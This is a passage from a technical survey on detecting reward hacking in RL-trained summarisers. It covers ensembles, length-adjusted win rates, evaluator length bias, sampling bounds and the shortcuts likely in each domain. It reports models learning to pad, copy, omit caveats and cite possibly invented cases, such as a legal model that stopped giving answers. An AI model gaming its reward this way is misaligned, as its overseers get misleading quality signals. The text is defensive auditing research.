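Programs can measure length, copy share, vacuous sentences and refusals at every checkpoint with very little compute. The auditor compares each measurement with its value for the reference policy and investigates any sharp change. In the question-answering experiment of Pham and colleagues, plain GRPO nearly doubled one model's copy share within the first half of training, so regular measurements would have revealed the problem well before training ended.

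Measures of copying are useful only as comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues estimated copying by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shares with its post, in the same order, and dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. Training on human feedback raised this figure from 49.0% to 53.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and lowered it from 48.9% to 46.0% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. The 46.0% would look like heavy copying to someone who did not know that the figure was 48.9% before training.

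None of these counts detects a missing caveat. To find such omissions, a reader can list the important facts in a few dozen long documents once, and auditors can then check how many of those facts each checkpoint's summaries contain. The list has to stay out of the reward, or the policy will be trained to pass this check too.

### Ensembles and shared errors

Auditors can also look for gaming by scoring each summary with several reward models. If the models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the policy may be exploiting its mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how far this helps in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and turned each copy into five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

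Reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data can still disagree about which summary is best. On Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models with different pretraining picked different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time, and they disagreed more as a policy was trained against one of them.

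An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models into one reward, for instance by taking their mean or median. The reward-model loss determines only the differences between a model's scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues made scores comparable across models by adding a small penalty that pulls each score towards zero.

Using an ensemble of reward models improved best-of-N selection of Reddit summaries. With the largest reward models, the selected summaries beat the supervised model's summaries in 85.3% of comparisons for a typical single model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. A still larger reward model judged the comparisons.

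However, averaging removes only the errors that the members do not share. If each of $m$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models cuts the error variance by 80% if their errors are independent, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. If every model gives padding an extra half point, the average does too, and the spread of scores still looks normal.

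In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reinforcement learning against an ensemble of reward models roughly doubled the length of Reddit summaries and doubled a measure of copying, although the training data only slightly favoured length or copying. A reward for factual consistency on news made summaries shorter and reduced the share of numbers in them, whether the policy trained against one reward model or the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models in the ensemble extrapolate in the same wrong direction once the policy moves far from the training data.

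Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that use one network with several output layers, members that differ only in small add-on weights, or an average of several reward models' weights. Members that share a pretrained network are likely to share more errors, so these savings may reduce the protection against gaming.

### Adjusting a win rate for length

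After training, the auditor compares the new policy's summaries with those of the supervised model. If the new ones are longer, the win rate includes whatever raters give for length. Stiennon and colleagues separated the two with a logistic regression fitted to all their human comparisons. For policies A and B with summary lengths $L_A$ and $L_B$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = (q_A - q_B) + b\,\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}.$$

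The term $q_A - q_B$ is the difference between the policies at equal length, and $b$ is the effect of length. Because each policy has its own term, the estimate of $b$ comes mainly from variation in length among comparisons of the same two policies. Setting the length ratio to 1 removes the length term and gives the adjusted win rate.

Suppose the new policy wins 70% of comparisons, its summaries are 1.4 times as long, and $b = 0.7$. The log odds of 70% are 0.847. Subtracting the length term, $0.7 \times \ln 1.4 = 0.236$, leaves 0.612, which is a win rate of about 65%. With $b = 1.4$, the adjusted rate would be 59%. The result is bad if the lead vanishes after the adjustment.

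The regression cannot distinguish useful extra words from padding. It also assumes that length has the same effect for every policy, which was clearly false in one of the study's experiments. On news articles, the lengths of summaries from different models hardly overlapped, so the researchers fitted a separate straight line for each model, relating length to quality on a seven-point scale. An extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on Reddit feedback, but only 0.14 for the human-written references.

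That difference is large enough to change whether the policy or the references score higher. The policy's summaries averaged 175 characters and scored 5.25, while the references averaged 314 and scored 5.54. Extending the policy's summaries to 314 characters would raise their score to 6.46 using the policy's own slope, well above the references, but only to 5.44 using the references' slope, slightly below them.

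Comparing summaries that already have similar lengths is safer than correcting for length with a regression. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of AI judges, keeps only articles whose human-written summaries have 95 to 105 words and prompts the language models for 100-word summaries. However, this method doesn't show how a policy performs when its summary length is unconstrained.

### Length bias in the evaluators

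Replacing people with a metric does not remove the length problem. Guo and Vosoughi (2023), in *Length Does Matter*, tested 14 summary metrics on news, how-to articles and Reddit posts. They compared summaries of different lengths while keeping the source and reference lengths roughly constant. Longer summaries might be better, so they then shuffled the summaries among the documents. A shuffled summary describes the wrong document, so extra length can't make it more useful.

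The table gives the predicted change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length:

| | News | How-to articles | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.72 | +1.43 | +0.32 |
| ROUGE-1, shuffled | +0.46 | +0.86 | +0.30 |
| BERTScore | +0.27 | +0.26 | −1.10 |
| BERTScore, shuffled | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

Guo and Vosoughi found that more than half of the effect of summary length on ROUGE-1 remained when the summaries were shuffled so that they were about something else. In the same test, BERTScore favoured shorter summaries, so an auditor who uses it to check a policy that writes very short summaries could mistake brevity for quality. Guo and Vosoughi also proposed correcting for length by predicting each metric's score at the reference's length. For most metrics, this improved agreement with human rankings of 14 summarisers, but the human ratings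 covered only 100 documents.

AI judges have a similar weakness. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges that is not specific to summaries, found that when judges picked a winner in pairs people had rated as ties, they picked the longer response 68.7% of the time. If people would call 30% of an auditor's pairs ties, and the judge always picks a winner, this preference alone raises the win rate of a policy with longer summaries by $0.3 \times (0.687 - 0.5)$, or 5.6 percentage points.

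The judges in the benchmark also favoured whichever response came first. Auditors usually deal with this by showing each pair in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts agree. Reversing the order doesn't correct a bias towards longer summaries, because it doesn't change their length.

On long documents, AI judges are still a better choice than overlap metrics such as ROUGE. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings on seven datasets, some with documents of up to 27,000 words. Overlap metrics had weak or even negative correlations with the ratings. AI judges did much better, especially on linguistic quality, but that is less useful for detecting gaming because a gamed summary may still be well written.

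### What reading a sample can rule out

People can also read a random sample of summaries and look for a particular exploit. If a fraction $p$ of all summaries have it and readers never overlook it, the chance of finding none in $n$ summaries is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with a clean sample:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an audit of 200 summaries finds no gaming, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 summaries in every million. Lowering that limit to 0.5% takes about 600 summaries with no gaming, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

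The limit is higher for long documents because readers overlook things. If readers notice only half of all missing caveats, the true rate could be as high as about 3% even when they find none in 200 summaries. An auditor can estimate how much readers miss by removing important facts from some summaries and counting how many of these omissions the readers find.

Auditors have to read many randomly sampled summaries to find a rare exploit. If 1% of summaries contain it, they need to read 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the exploit raises the reward a lot, it should be more common among the summaries with the highest rewards. If 10% of those contain it, reading 29 gives the same chance. Auditors still need a random sample to estimate how common the exploit is across all summaries.

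### The tests side by side

| Test | Input | Computation | Bad result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: controlled edits | Pairs that differ in one known way | Share ranked correctly, with a significance test | Reward model does worse than people | Exploits nobody thought of |
| During: gold curve | The same documents at each checkpoint | Proxy and gold scores against KL | Gold falls while proxy rises | Gaming outweighed by real gains |
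| During: feature counts | All the policy's summaries | Length, copying, vacuous sentences and refusals, compared with the reference policy | A sharp change | Omissions and close paraphrase |
| During: ensemble | The same summaries, several reward models | Spread of scores | Growing disagreement | Errors that all members share |
| After: length regression | Pairwise judgements and lengths | Win rate at equal length | The lead vanishes | Whether the extra words were useful |
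| After: held-out evaluator | Summaries from before and after training | Change in its score | No gain, or a loss | Biases it shares with the proxy |
| After: manual reading | A random sample | Upper limit of about $3/n$ if clean | More cases than before training | Rare or hard-to-see faults |

### When the held-out judge shares the bias

The most serious objection to this procedure is that the held-out evaluator may share the reward model's bias. Suppose the reward model overscores padded summaries by 0.6 points and the held-out evaluator overscores them by 0.3. A policy that learns to pad every summary will then score higher on both, even though its summaries are no better.

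An evaluator kept out of the training run can still miss gaming if its own training data contain the same accidental regularities as the reward model's. Eisenstein and colleagues found signs of this when they evaluated policies with two models. One was a large reward model that was not used in reinforcement learning but was trained on the same preference data as the training rewards. The other was PaLM-2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. The evaluation with PaLM-2 revealed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as the policies drifted further from the supervised model.

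Judges from different developers can share a bias towards length. In *PRIMEAPE*, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B did so by 9.9. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them about 2 points less than people did. An auditor can first run the padding and deletion tests on each candidate judge, then choose two with opposite biases. If both show an improvement, length bias is unlikely to explain it.

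An evaluator also stops being held out once its scores influence the summariser. In *LLM-ReSum*, a judge's feedback guides the revision of each summary, so Nguyen and colleagues needed human evaluators to confirm that the revisions were better. A judge has some influence even if it is only used to choose the final checkpoint. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each gets 200 separate comparisons, the winner's score will be about 6 points too high on average, by chance. Scoring the winner again on new documents corrects that error, but the judge's biases remain.

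Automatic judges don't help if they all neglect the same part of a document, such as page 31. Raters who only skim the document don't help either, since the reward model may have learned its bias from people who skimmed. The remaining check is for a few people to read whole documents and rate some of the summaries that every automatic judge scored highly, because an audit that looks only for disagreement among the judges will miss them.

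## How gaming differs between kinds of text

An auditor with little time should first test for the shortcut that is easiest for the model to learn on the documents in question. A shortcut is easy to learn if the reference policy already uses it often or if it earns a lot of extra reward, and both depend on the kind of text.

Copying the first sentences of a news article gives a passable summary because the main facts come first, but copying the start of a judgment would miss the ruling, which usually comes at the end. Good summaries of contracts quote a lot, so a supervised summariser that has learned to quote needs to drift only a little further to copy too much. Padding is harder to notice where reference summaries are long. Most rewards don't depend on how much harm an omission could do, so leaving out a drug allergy, which could kill a patient, may lower a coverage score no more than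 leaving out a minor symptom. Raters who lack the expertise to judge the substance of a summary may go by its length or its technical vocabulary.

### From Reddit posts to news

The best measurements of a change of domain come from Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their reward model on Reddit posts and then tested it on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. It agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and labellers agreed with one another on 66.9%. The researchers also measured how often some simple rules agreed with labellers:

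| Agreement with a labeller | Posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 6.7B reward model, trained on posts | 69.7% | 66.5% |
| Choose the longer summary | 56.9% | 62.4% |
| Choose the summary that copies more | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| Choose the summary with the higher ROUGE | 56.9% | 55.2% |

The reward model transferred well to news, but there it beat the rule of choosing the longer summary by only 4 points, compared with 13 on posts. It scored the longer of two news summaries higher 64.7% of the time. Training a policy on news against this reward model would therefore clearly encourage longer summaries. The researchers did not train such a policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

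Copying shows the opposite pattern. Labellers slightly favoured the summary that copied more from a post, but copying did not predict their choices between summaries of news.

These two columns differ in more than the kind of text. The summaries came from different supervised models with different sampling settings. The researchers also kept the human-written summaries of posts within a narrow range of lengths, which limited how much length could matter. For news, they told labellers to put less weight on fluency because the reference summaries were originally bullet points.

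The position of the key content also differs. Labellers rated a news article's first three sentences above its reference summary, and length accounts for most of that gap. Part of the rest comes from the references, which are "highlights" from the news sites, often written on the assumption that the reader had seen the headline. The dataset omits headlines. In 20 of 143 comparisons, labellers rated the opening sentences at least 3 points higher on the seven-point scale, and they favoured the reference by a similar margin in only 7.

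The opening of a Reddit post has no such advantage. The larger reward model scored the human-written summary above the first three sentences of a post 56.4% of the time, and above three random sentences 59.5% of the time, so the opening did hardly better than a random selection. Labellers also gave low ratings to summaries copied from the start of a post.

For news, the researchers fitted a straight line to each system's ratings to estimate how much quality rises with every extra 100 characters. The last column is their word-pair measure of copying:

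| System | Characters | Rating (1 to 7) | Gain per 100 characters | Overlap with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on posts, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 | 56.9% |
| Human feedback on posts, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 | 51.2% |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 | Not reported |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 | 36.8% |
| T5, supervised on news, 11B | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 | 68.8% |
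| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 | 100% |

Training on feedback about posts raised the rating of news summaries by 0.84 points over the supervised model of the same size. The summaries also grew by 48 characters. Judging by the two models' slopes of rating against length, that growth is worth between 0.18 and 0.42 points, so at least half of the improvement came from something other than length. However, the slope of 0.87 points per 100 characters needs careful interpretation, because the lengths of that policy's summaries had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, and 100 extra characters would take them far beyond the range of the data.

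The kind of text also affects how much a policy copies before it is trained on that text. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy had an overlap of 46.0% on posts and 51.2% on news, while the smaller one had 53.3% on posts and 64.8% on news. If a reference policy already copies this much on news, a KL penalty discourages further copying less on news than on posts.

### Scientific papers and government reports

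Scientific papers usually have an abstract and government reports an executive summary, so a summariser can find fluent, supported sentences about the main findings without reading the body, where the limitations often are. The *MMLDSum-LLM* experiment, whose documents included academic papers, showed no sign of overoptimisation, but its keyword reward allows summaries that omit limitations.

Nguyen and colleagues provide a way to estimate which proxies would allow omissions. They compared automatic scores with human ratings using the correlation $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of summarisers that the scores and ratings rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. In the table, the support checker is SummaC-CV, the AI judges are a majority vote of three open models, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

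| Automatic score and human rating | News | Scientific papers | Government reports | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support checker, accuracy | 0.65* | 0.70* | 0.21 | 0 |
| Support checker, coverage | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.58* | 0.11 |
| AI judges, accuracy | 0.84* | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| AI judges, coverage | 0.76* | 0.53* | 0 | 0.95* |

On scientific papers, the checker ranked about 56 of the 66 pairs of summarisers in the same order as people did for accuracy. Its scores had almost no relation to coverage, so a policy trained on them could omit important results without being penalised. On government reports, the AI judges' coverage scores were unrelated to people's. These scores would probably be of little use as a reward for such reports, even if they worked well on news.

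The checker's correlation of 0.58 with coverage on government reports is odd, because a checker of this kind does not test for omissions. It may be a coincidence, since the results for papers and for reports each rest on 12 summarisers and 17 documents. The judges were also small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.6 showed no collapse on sources of up to 32,000 tokens in Subramanian's tests, though those tests did not ask it to rate coverage.

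The documents were also probably shorter than the paper implies. It lists the average government report at 27,631 words, but this looks like a character count. The paper also lists an average of 227 words for summaries of Reddit posts, though Stiennon and colleagues wanted to keep those summaries under 48 tokens. If these are character counts, the government reports averaged about 4,500 words, and the scientific papers were about as long.

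Summaries of the reports were nearly three times as long as summaries of the papers (2,658 units versus 972). If the units are characters, 50 words of filler would make up about 11% of a typical report summary and 31% of a typical paper summary. Raters would probably overlook the filler more easily in the report summary, though this is an inference from the lengths because the study did not test padding.

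### Law

Some legal summarisers can't avoid copying. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Extractive Legal Summarization* (2021) trains a policy with PPO to select sentences from a document. With $y_i$ for the decision about sentence $s_i$ of document $D$, and $S$ for the finished summary, the reward at step $i$ is

$$r_i = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid s_i, D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i, D)} + \mathbb{1}(i=n)\,R(S).$$

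The indicator $\mathbb{1}(i=n)$ means that the policy receives the quality score $R(S)$ only at the last step. Copying is the policy's task, so it cannot count as gaming here, and an auditor should look instead for badly chosen sentences. The KL penalty has one term for each decision about a sentence, so it can accumulate with the length of the judgment. For a policy that writes its own text, the penalty has one term for each token of the summary.

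*ReGal* (2025) applies PPO to Indian court judgments, with a reward model trained to score summaries by n-gram overlap (shared sequences of words). The paper acknowledges that its reward model may not capture nuanced preferences and legal reasoning. Overlap is especially risky for rulings because a summary can report the opposite outcome and lose very little reward. For example, "The appeal is allowed with costs" shares five of its six words with "The appeal is dismissed with costs". Judgments also contain many stock phrases, which a policy could learn to repeat.

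Overlap is still a better guide for legal texts than for most others, because the exact terms matter. Nguyen and colleagues had six models summarise 30 patents, and three master's students in computer science and engineering rated the results. The models' rankings by ROUGE-1 and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.80, although this was not statistically significant with so few models. Changing the terms can introduce errors, as when one model turned "RIBS", short for "Radio Interface Based Synchronization", into "bribs coordination".

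On the same patents, three models mostly copied long phrases and scored well on ROUGE, but the students gave their summaries low ratings for clarity. Models that wrote shorter summaries omitted important claims and still received high ratings for accuracy. The study did not train the models against any of these scores, so these faults are not evidence of gaming. They suggest, however, that a ROUGE reward would encourage unclear summaries copied from the patents, and that an accuracy reward would encourage leaving out important claims.

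The clearest legal case of gaming comes from question answering, not summarisation. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and gave nothing for a correct answer. The prompt told the model to finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". On 320 test questions, the results were:

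| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy collapsed because the model stopped giving answers. The reward for length increased up to about 308 words, but the researchers capped responses at 256 tokens, which is too few for 308 words. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, so many were probably cut off before the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. The higher accuracy on answered questions is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability, because it is based on about 35 answers.

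Length had the smallest weight in the reward. By the study's baseline figures, 86 extra words add about 0.4 points, while the total reward rose by roughly 2.2 points during training. A minor reward term can therefore cause most of the damage if it pushes the text against a hard limit. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.02 did not prevent this. Accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training, while the logged divergence was still below 0.01.

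The researchers extracted 12 case names from the trained model's responses to the smaller test set, and all 12 passed a check that they had the form of real case names. The most frequent, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times. In summarisation, a program could catch invented citations by searching for them in the source, but the search would not show whether a genuine citation mattered to the decision.

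The experiment used one model and one random seed, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, a summary of a judgment may reach its length limit before the ruling if it follows the judgment's order and the reward favours detail. Sahoo and Shenk recommend putting the answer first and ending the length reward below the limit. A legal summariser could likewise open with the outcome of the case.

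### Clinical notes

Discharge notes, which doctors write when a patient leaves hospital, are long and repetitive, and a decisive detail can appear anywhere in them. In *RASPER*, Hadizadeh Moghaddam, Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to summarise these notes for a second model that predicts what will happen to the patient. They first trained the summariser to imitate summaries by GPT-5.4 mini, then trained it with PPO and a KL weight of 0.02.

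The predictor reads the summaries together with the patient's recorded codes for diagnoses, medications and procedures. For readmission to hospital, its loss $\ell_i$ is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened to patient $i$. The reward is

$$r_i = \bar{\ell}_i - \ell_i,$$

where $\bar{\ell}_i$ is the average of the five lowest losses for the same patient while the predictor was training alone. This comparison makes the reward less dependent on how hard a patient's outcome is to predict. The researchers then rescale the rewards within each batch and limit them to values between −2 and 2.

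The reward improved prediction on patients outside the training set. The table gives the AUC for readmission, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking, on two collections of American hospital records:

| Input to the predictor | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Codes and full notes | 0.674 | 0.691 |
| Codes and GPT-5.4 mini summaries | 0.689 | 0.708 |
| Codes and supervised summaries | 0.684 | 0.701 |
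| Codes and summaries after PPO | 0.704 | 0.725 |
| Summaries after PPO, without codes | 0.661 | 0.685 |

All the reported comparisons measure prediction, so they don't show whether the summaries stayed accurate or complete. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues say they did not study summary length in depth and warn that the summaries may omit relevant information or introduce errors.

Gaming of this reward may show up as diagnoses missing from the summary. The predictor already receives the diagnoses as codes, so repeating them in the summary barely raises the reward. The researchers intended this, because they wanted summaries that add to the codes. But a doctor who read only the summary could miss the patient's main diagnosis, and the reward would not fall.

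A policy could also write conclusions for the predictor instead of evidence. A clinical summary might, for example, state a high risk of readmission that nothing in the note supports. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* found that rewards based on log-probabilities were particularly prone to gaming. With such a reward, raising the probability of the correct outcome from 60% to 99% adds 0.50, even though the prediction was already right.

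The predictor also continues to learn while the summariser trains, so the two could come to rely on wording that is uninformative to other models or to people. The researchers tried three language models in their system but did not report giving the finished summaries to a new predictor, which would test this directly. Gaming through padding is unlikely because the limit of 128 tokens per summary during PPO leaves little room for it. The limit also makes omissions unavoidable, and a clinician would have to judge whether the summaries kept the right details.

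### Meetings and fiction

None of the training experiments discussed here tested for shortcuts on meeting transcripts, so the likely ones have to be inferred from how support checkers work. Minutes should record decisions, but most of a transcript is discussion. If a councillor proposes delaying the water company's price rise and the council votes the proposal down an hour later, the sentence "A councillor proposed delaying the price rise" passes a support checker whether or not the summary mentions the vote. A policy could therefore fill its summary with accurate reports of who said what and leave out the decisions. Verbatim copying may be less effective than in news, because speech is full of false starts that raters would notice.

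Ordinary readers can judge a summary of a novel, but only after spending many hours reading the book. Important events often come late or change the meaning of earlier ones, and good summaries rarely quote. The one suspicious habit in the book study was the stock opening "[X] reflects". Mujahid and colleagues' results for science fiction suggest that a faithfulness reward might favour a bare list of events.

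### The domains side by side

None of the studies in this comparison trained one model against one reward, with one KL penalty, on several kinds of text. Ziegler and colleagues came closest. They used the same method on posts and news and found more copying on news, but labellers judged the two kinds of text separately, so the reward differed as well as the text. A direct test would be to train a single summariser on a mixture of documents and compare its summaries with the reference policy's for length, copying and omissions on each kind of text.

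Until someone runs such a test, the shortcuts below are best treated as a list of what to check first.

| Domain | Likely shortcut | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Longer summaries | Policies wrote more than the human authors did (Stiennon and colleagues) | Direct, short texts |
| News | Copying, especially from the opening | Policies copied whole sentences 98% of the time (Ziegler and colleagues) | Direct, short texts |
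| Scientific papers | Omitting findings and limitations | Checker scores had almost no relation to coverage (Nguyen and colleagues) | Inferred |
| Government reports | Padding, or copying the executive summary | Long summaries, and AI judges that could not rate coverage (Nguyen and colleagues) | Inferred |
| Law | Citations, jargon and detail in place of the ruling | Legal answers grew until most had no conclusion (Sahoo and Shenk) | Related task |
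| Clinical notes | Omitting what the predictor knows, or asserting a risk | The form of the reward, with no test for gaming (Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues) | Inferred |
| Meetings | Reporting remarks instead of decisions | How support checkers score sentences | Inferred |
| Fiction | Stock phrases | "[X] reflects" became common during training (Wu and colleagues) | Direct, cause unconfirmed |
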